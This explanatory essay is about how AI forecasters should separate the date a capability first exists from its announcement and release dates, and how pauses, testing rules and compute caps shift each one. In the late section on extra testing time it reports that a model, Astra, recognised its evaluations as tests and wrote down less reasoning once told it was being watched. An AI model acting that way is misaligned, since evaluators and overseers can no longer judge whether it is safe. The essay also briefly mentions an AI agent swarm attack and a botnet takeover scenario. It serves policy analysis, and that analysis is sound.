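### The date in each forecast

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". An announcement can come long after the capability exists, and a release may never follow. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff began using it, and didn't offer it to the public. If Mythos had met the question's definition, Metaculus would have recorded a date at least six weeks after the capability existed. Competition can also change when a model is announced without changing when it exists or is released, because a developer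 can respond to a rival's launch by announcing a model that it won't sell for months.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts on when most of its panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Panel members can judge only what they can see, so secrecy delays their agreement. They may also disagree about the definition for years after anyone can use such a system. A forecast of this kind will usually give the latest date.

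The AI Futures Project forecasts when an automated coder, an AI system that can do the engineering side of AI research, would exist if progress were as fast as technically feasible. This is the closest of the three to a capability date. Because of that condition, a pause or a new law can't make the forecast wrong, but estimating when the system will actually exist requires adding any expected delay. Fierce competition is not a reason to subtract time, since the condition already assumes that developers hurry. New investment is a reason to change the forecast only if it changes what is feasible.

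Suppose that a developer first has a general AI system on 1 March 2030, announces it on 1 June and starts selling it on 1 September, and that most of the panel accepts the claim by March 2031. A perfect forecaster would answer March 2030 for a question about capability, June 2030 for Metaculus and March 2031 for the panel. Averaging the three answers would give 1 August 2030, which is not the date of any of these events.

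Forecasts of accidents need the date when a capability first exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) warned that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The Hugging Face attack happened before release, and a worse one could too, so the next model's launch date is of little use in predicting when such an attack could happen.

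### Forecasts built on revenue

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one guide to progress. Revenue has an advantage over test scores because customers pay for useful work, and a developer can't raise revenue just by training a model to do well on a test. But customers pay only for models that have been released, so revenue depends on the release lag as well as on capability.

Suppose a forecaster expects an automated coder to exist when AI companies earn 27 times as much as they do today, and that each year of research triples the value of their products. If the lag between development and release stays constant, revenue triples every year and reaches that level in three years. Now suppose that over the past year developers cut the lag from seven months to one. Customers received 18 months of progress in 12 months, and revenue grew 5.2-fold. A forecaster who expects that growth to continue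 will predict the automated coder in two years instead of three. The shorter lag gave a one-time gain of six months in when products were released, but it moved the forecast twelve months earlier.

Real revenue could contain an error of this kind. Todd estimated that the leading developers' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. If products had kept gaining value at the 2024 rate, cutting the lag by four months during 2025 would have produced the faster growth. Developers haven't published enough dates to check this, and there are other possible explanations, such as better sales teams and new uses for old models. If developers instead start holding models back for longer, a forecast based on revenue will give dates that are too late.

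Forecasts based on public launches have the same problem, even when the dates are exact. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated that Claude's time horizon had doubled 2.86 times in two months, from about 12 hours to 87. The two months run from the release of Claude Opus 4.6 to the announcement of Mythos Preview. The same jump would span less than three weeks if counted to the day staff began using Mythos, and four months if counted to June, when the public got a model of the same class. None of these figures is the time the research took, which also depends on when Opus 4.6 first existed.

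Release delays can also distort comparisons between countries. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, judging by public releases. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to this gap, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. If American companies released their models two months sooner, their lead would appear to grow to nine months, even if neither side could build anything new.

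Forecasters could avoid these errors by dating each model from the end of its training. METR had such dates for three unreleased Anthropic models because the company gave it access to internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

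### Revising a forecast after news

The table gives the revision that each kind of news justifies on its own.

| News | Capability date | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| A rival launches a model | Almost no change, or a few weeks earlier if the launch attracts lasting investment | Earlier, by no more than the lag that competing models still have left |
| A developer shortens its testing window | No direct change | Earlier by at most the time cut, and unchanged if something else was holding up the launch |
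| Developers sharply raise capital spending | Earlier, once the new chips are running, unless the money mostly raises prices | Earlier by about the same amount |
| A developer holds back a finished model | No direct change | Later by the length of the hold, or less if a rival releases an equivalent |
| A developer pauses training | Later by at most the length of the pause, and by much less if other research continues or a rival is close | Later by about as much as the capability date |

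These revisions cover only what the event causes, but news can also justify a revision by revealing something that had already happened. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed that reasoning training worked on a large scale, although the company said little about its methods. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that competitors then redirected their work towards a goal they knew was reachable, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A forecaster who had doubted reasoning training should have brought many capability dates forward that September because of the discovery itself, which OpenAI had made before the launch.

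News that a company is holding back a model can move forecasts of when a capability will exist and when it will be released in opposite directions. When Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking skills, people learned that those skills had arrived sooner than many had expected. They then had reason to forecast earlier dates for capabilities and later dates for releases.

Pauses need the most care, because a pause can last many times longer than the delay it causes. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* gives the dates as November to January. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to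 three days. Research continues during the pause, so the postponed run can start with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but even five times the estimate would be about two weeks.

### A worked revision

On 1 January 2027, a forecaster expects an AI capability to first exist on 1 January 2030 and to be released to the public on 1 July 2030. The forecaster then receives three pieces of news.

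The leading developers announce more capital spending. The forecaster expects this to make computing power grow 10% faster from mid-2028, when the new data centres open. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the final 18 months of progress would then take 16.4 months, so the capability would exist 1.6 months earlier.

The developer most likely to reach the capability first also cuts four weeks from its safety tests. Its release lag falls by just two weeks, because the tests were delaying its launches by only that long.

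Finally, the same developer postpones a pre-training run by six weeks. Using Lifland's estimate, the forecaster adds three days to the capability date.

The capability date moves from 1 January 2030 to mid-November 2029, about a month and a half earlier. The release date moves from 1 July to about 1 May 2030, two months earlier, and the shorter tests account for half a month of that. Someone who took the six-week postponement at face value would have thought it cancelled out nearly all of the effect of the new spending.

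Few people can forecast AI to within two months, so the revision is easier to interpret as a change in probability. Suppose the forecaster gave the capability a 50% chance of existing by 1 January 2030, and that chance was rising by 20 percentage points a year around that date. Moving the forecast a month and a half earlier raises the chance to 52.5%. The chance of a release by 1 July rises from 50% to about 53%.

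### Policies that change each date

Rules can target either the date a capability first exists or the date it is released, and people often use the same words for both kinds of rule. *Common Dreams*, for instance, described Amodei's latest proposals as a way to curb the risks of new models "before they are rolled out to the public" (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026), but several of the proposals apply much earlier, when a company trains a model or uses it internally.

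| Policy | Capability date | Release lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before public release | Little direct change | Longer, if the tests hold up the launch |
| Mandatory checks before training or internal use | Later, if the checks hold up research | Little direct change |
| A 14-day wait before a new model may help build stronger ones | About 2 weeks later for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | No direct change |
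| The same rule with a 60–90 day wait | About 2 months later for full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work | No direct change |
| A cap on computing power for AI research | Later, by an amount that depends on the cap | No direct change |
| The White House Accord | No limit on speed | No fixed delay |

Mandatory testing may add less to the lag between development and release than it seems to. thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release and use outside testers. A law requiring 30 days of tests would not delay a company that already tests for 30 days. It would matter if it applied to companies that test less, or if a regulator could block a model that fails.

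ChinaTalk says that holding finished models for longer "isn't pacing", because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. That is right for the leading developers, but longer holds could slow their followers. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). ChinaTalk cites an estimate that distillation saves them about six and a half months. If American companies held every model for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, and they might reach new capabilities nearly six months later.

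The estimates for waiting periods come from Lifland. Amodei proposed the 60–90 day version as legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and has to wait until May before using it for research. Until then, its researchers rely on the previous model, though the company could sell the new one to customers. The researchers lose little if the older model is nearly as helpful, or if people still do most of the work. As models take over more of the research, each delay makes the next model late, which delays the one after it. This plausibly explains why the delay to white-collar automation can be longer than the waiting period.

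Lifland generously assumes that the 60–90 day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. His figures are also medians from very wide ranges. Such a rule may never pass. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and after the November elections the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto. If the rule has a 20% chance of starting on time, the expected delay to full automation of AI research is about 12 days.

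Lifland thinks limits on computing power for AI research are more promising than rules that block a model when its safety falls behind its abilities. ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of how long such limits would delay a capability. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which past trends suggest should give them a 13-month lead. Since 16 is four doublings, each halving of computing power would cause a delay of a little over three months. Even a drastic cap might therefore delay a capability by less than half a year, unless it also slowed later growth.

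### Amodei's "extra year or two"

Amodei's September essay is about the capability date. He wrote that the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if developers had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability and used it for alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals people intend. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive people well enough to be worth studying. Current models can do both, so researchers can now learn from studying them.

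He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The evaluators don't delay anything by themselves, but they could show whether a company is keeping a promise to go slower.

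Amodei's later measures would provide much less time than he asked for. By Lifland's estimates, the longer waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by two months and white-collar automation by less than half a year. The proposed legislation would also let the government block training, which could add to the delay, but nobody can say how much without knowing how often officials would use that power.

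Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate that agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about how much safety work remains, which forecasts of AI capabilities can't settle.

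### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it sets out four layers of protection for each company: internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Its text suggests that turning the steps into law later may make sense.

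It sets no limit on speed, so it gives a forecaster no direct reason to predict a later date for a capability. In Gan's model, competing developers would still take 18 months to get through the takeoff period, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research.

Better safety could bring the capability date forward. Suppose auditors got every developer in Gan's model to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The developers would feel safer going fast and would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. Under Gan's arrival formula, this would shorten the takeoff period to about 16 months. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to 54%, because the extra safety work outweighs the extra speed. Real companies would probably speed up less, because they would lose revenue by taking computing power from customers, and the model doesn't include that loss.

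### What an extra month is worth

If a capability arrives a month later, nobody has it during that month. Staff can't cause an accident with it, spies can't steal it, and the developer can't use it to build something stronger. Safety researchers can use the month only to study weaker models, so how useful it is to them depends on whether those models have the same problems as the stronger one. Amodei compared safety research on earlier models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

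A month between a capability's existence and its release gives researchers time to study the real system and find its particular faults. It also gives defenders time to prepare for what the system can do, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos. But the developer already risks an accident or theft during that month. It may also use the model to build the next one, which then arrives before anyone has finished learning from the first.

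Extra time for testing may reveal less than expected. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that evaluators found Astra recognised about half of its tests as tests. When they told the model that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less of it down. The evaluators told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Another month could have helped if the evaluators had spent it developing better tests, but running the same tests for longer might not have.

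Delaying the development of a capability gives governments more time to write rules and companies more time to repair their software. A longer release lag does this only if people know what is coming. If the developer keeps the model secret, the lag gives the public less warning.

The main argument for early release is that people adapt to AI largely by using it and seeing others use it. Teachers changed the homework they assigned after students got ChatGPT, and leaders at Google and Meta changed their plans then too. If a developer releases each model soon after building it, people encounter AI progress in smaller steps and have more time to react before the next model exists.

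| Time between new levels of capability | Release lag | Time the public has with one level before the next exists |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | None: the next level exists a month before the public gets this one |
| 18 months | 7 months | 11 months |

A developer that adds six months of testing without slowing its research cuts the public's time to adapt from 11 months to five. If it also slows its research so that each new level of capability takes 18 months, it can keep the longer tests and still give the public 11 months.

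The argument is weaker if early releases bring the next capability forward. Suppose a developer releases a model six months sooner, and the money and attention this attracts speed up the next level by three weeks. The public still gains more than five months with the model before the next level arrives. If the next level also arrives six months sooner, as Simeon's reasoning about Anthropic and ChatGPT implies, the public gains no extra time. Estimates of how much ChatGPT sped up the next level are mostly between a week and three months, which supports early release on this point, but they all rest on guesses.

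Time to adapt also helps little when one person can do irreversible harm. People can learn to recognise scams and change how they set exams, and they usually survive their mistakes along the way, but they can't learn the same way from a model that helps someone make a deadly virus. With hacking, restricted access to Mythos gave defenders a head start, which suggests that developers should release dangerous abilities in stages and ordinary ones quickly.

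The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, would combine slower research with wider use. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes too dangerous. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety work and into spreading existing AI faster. Society would then have more time between new levels of capability and more practice with each one. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, particularly if governments regulate badly. For now they recommend preparations that would be worth making even if automated research turns out to be harmless.
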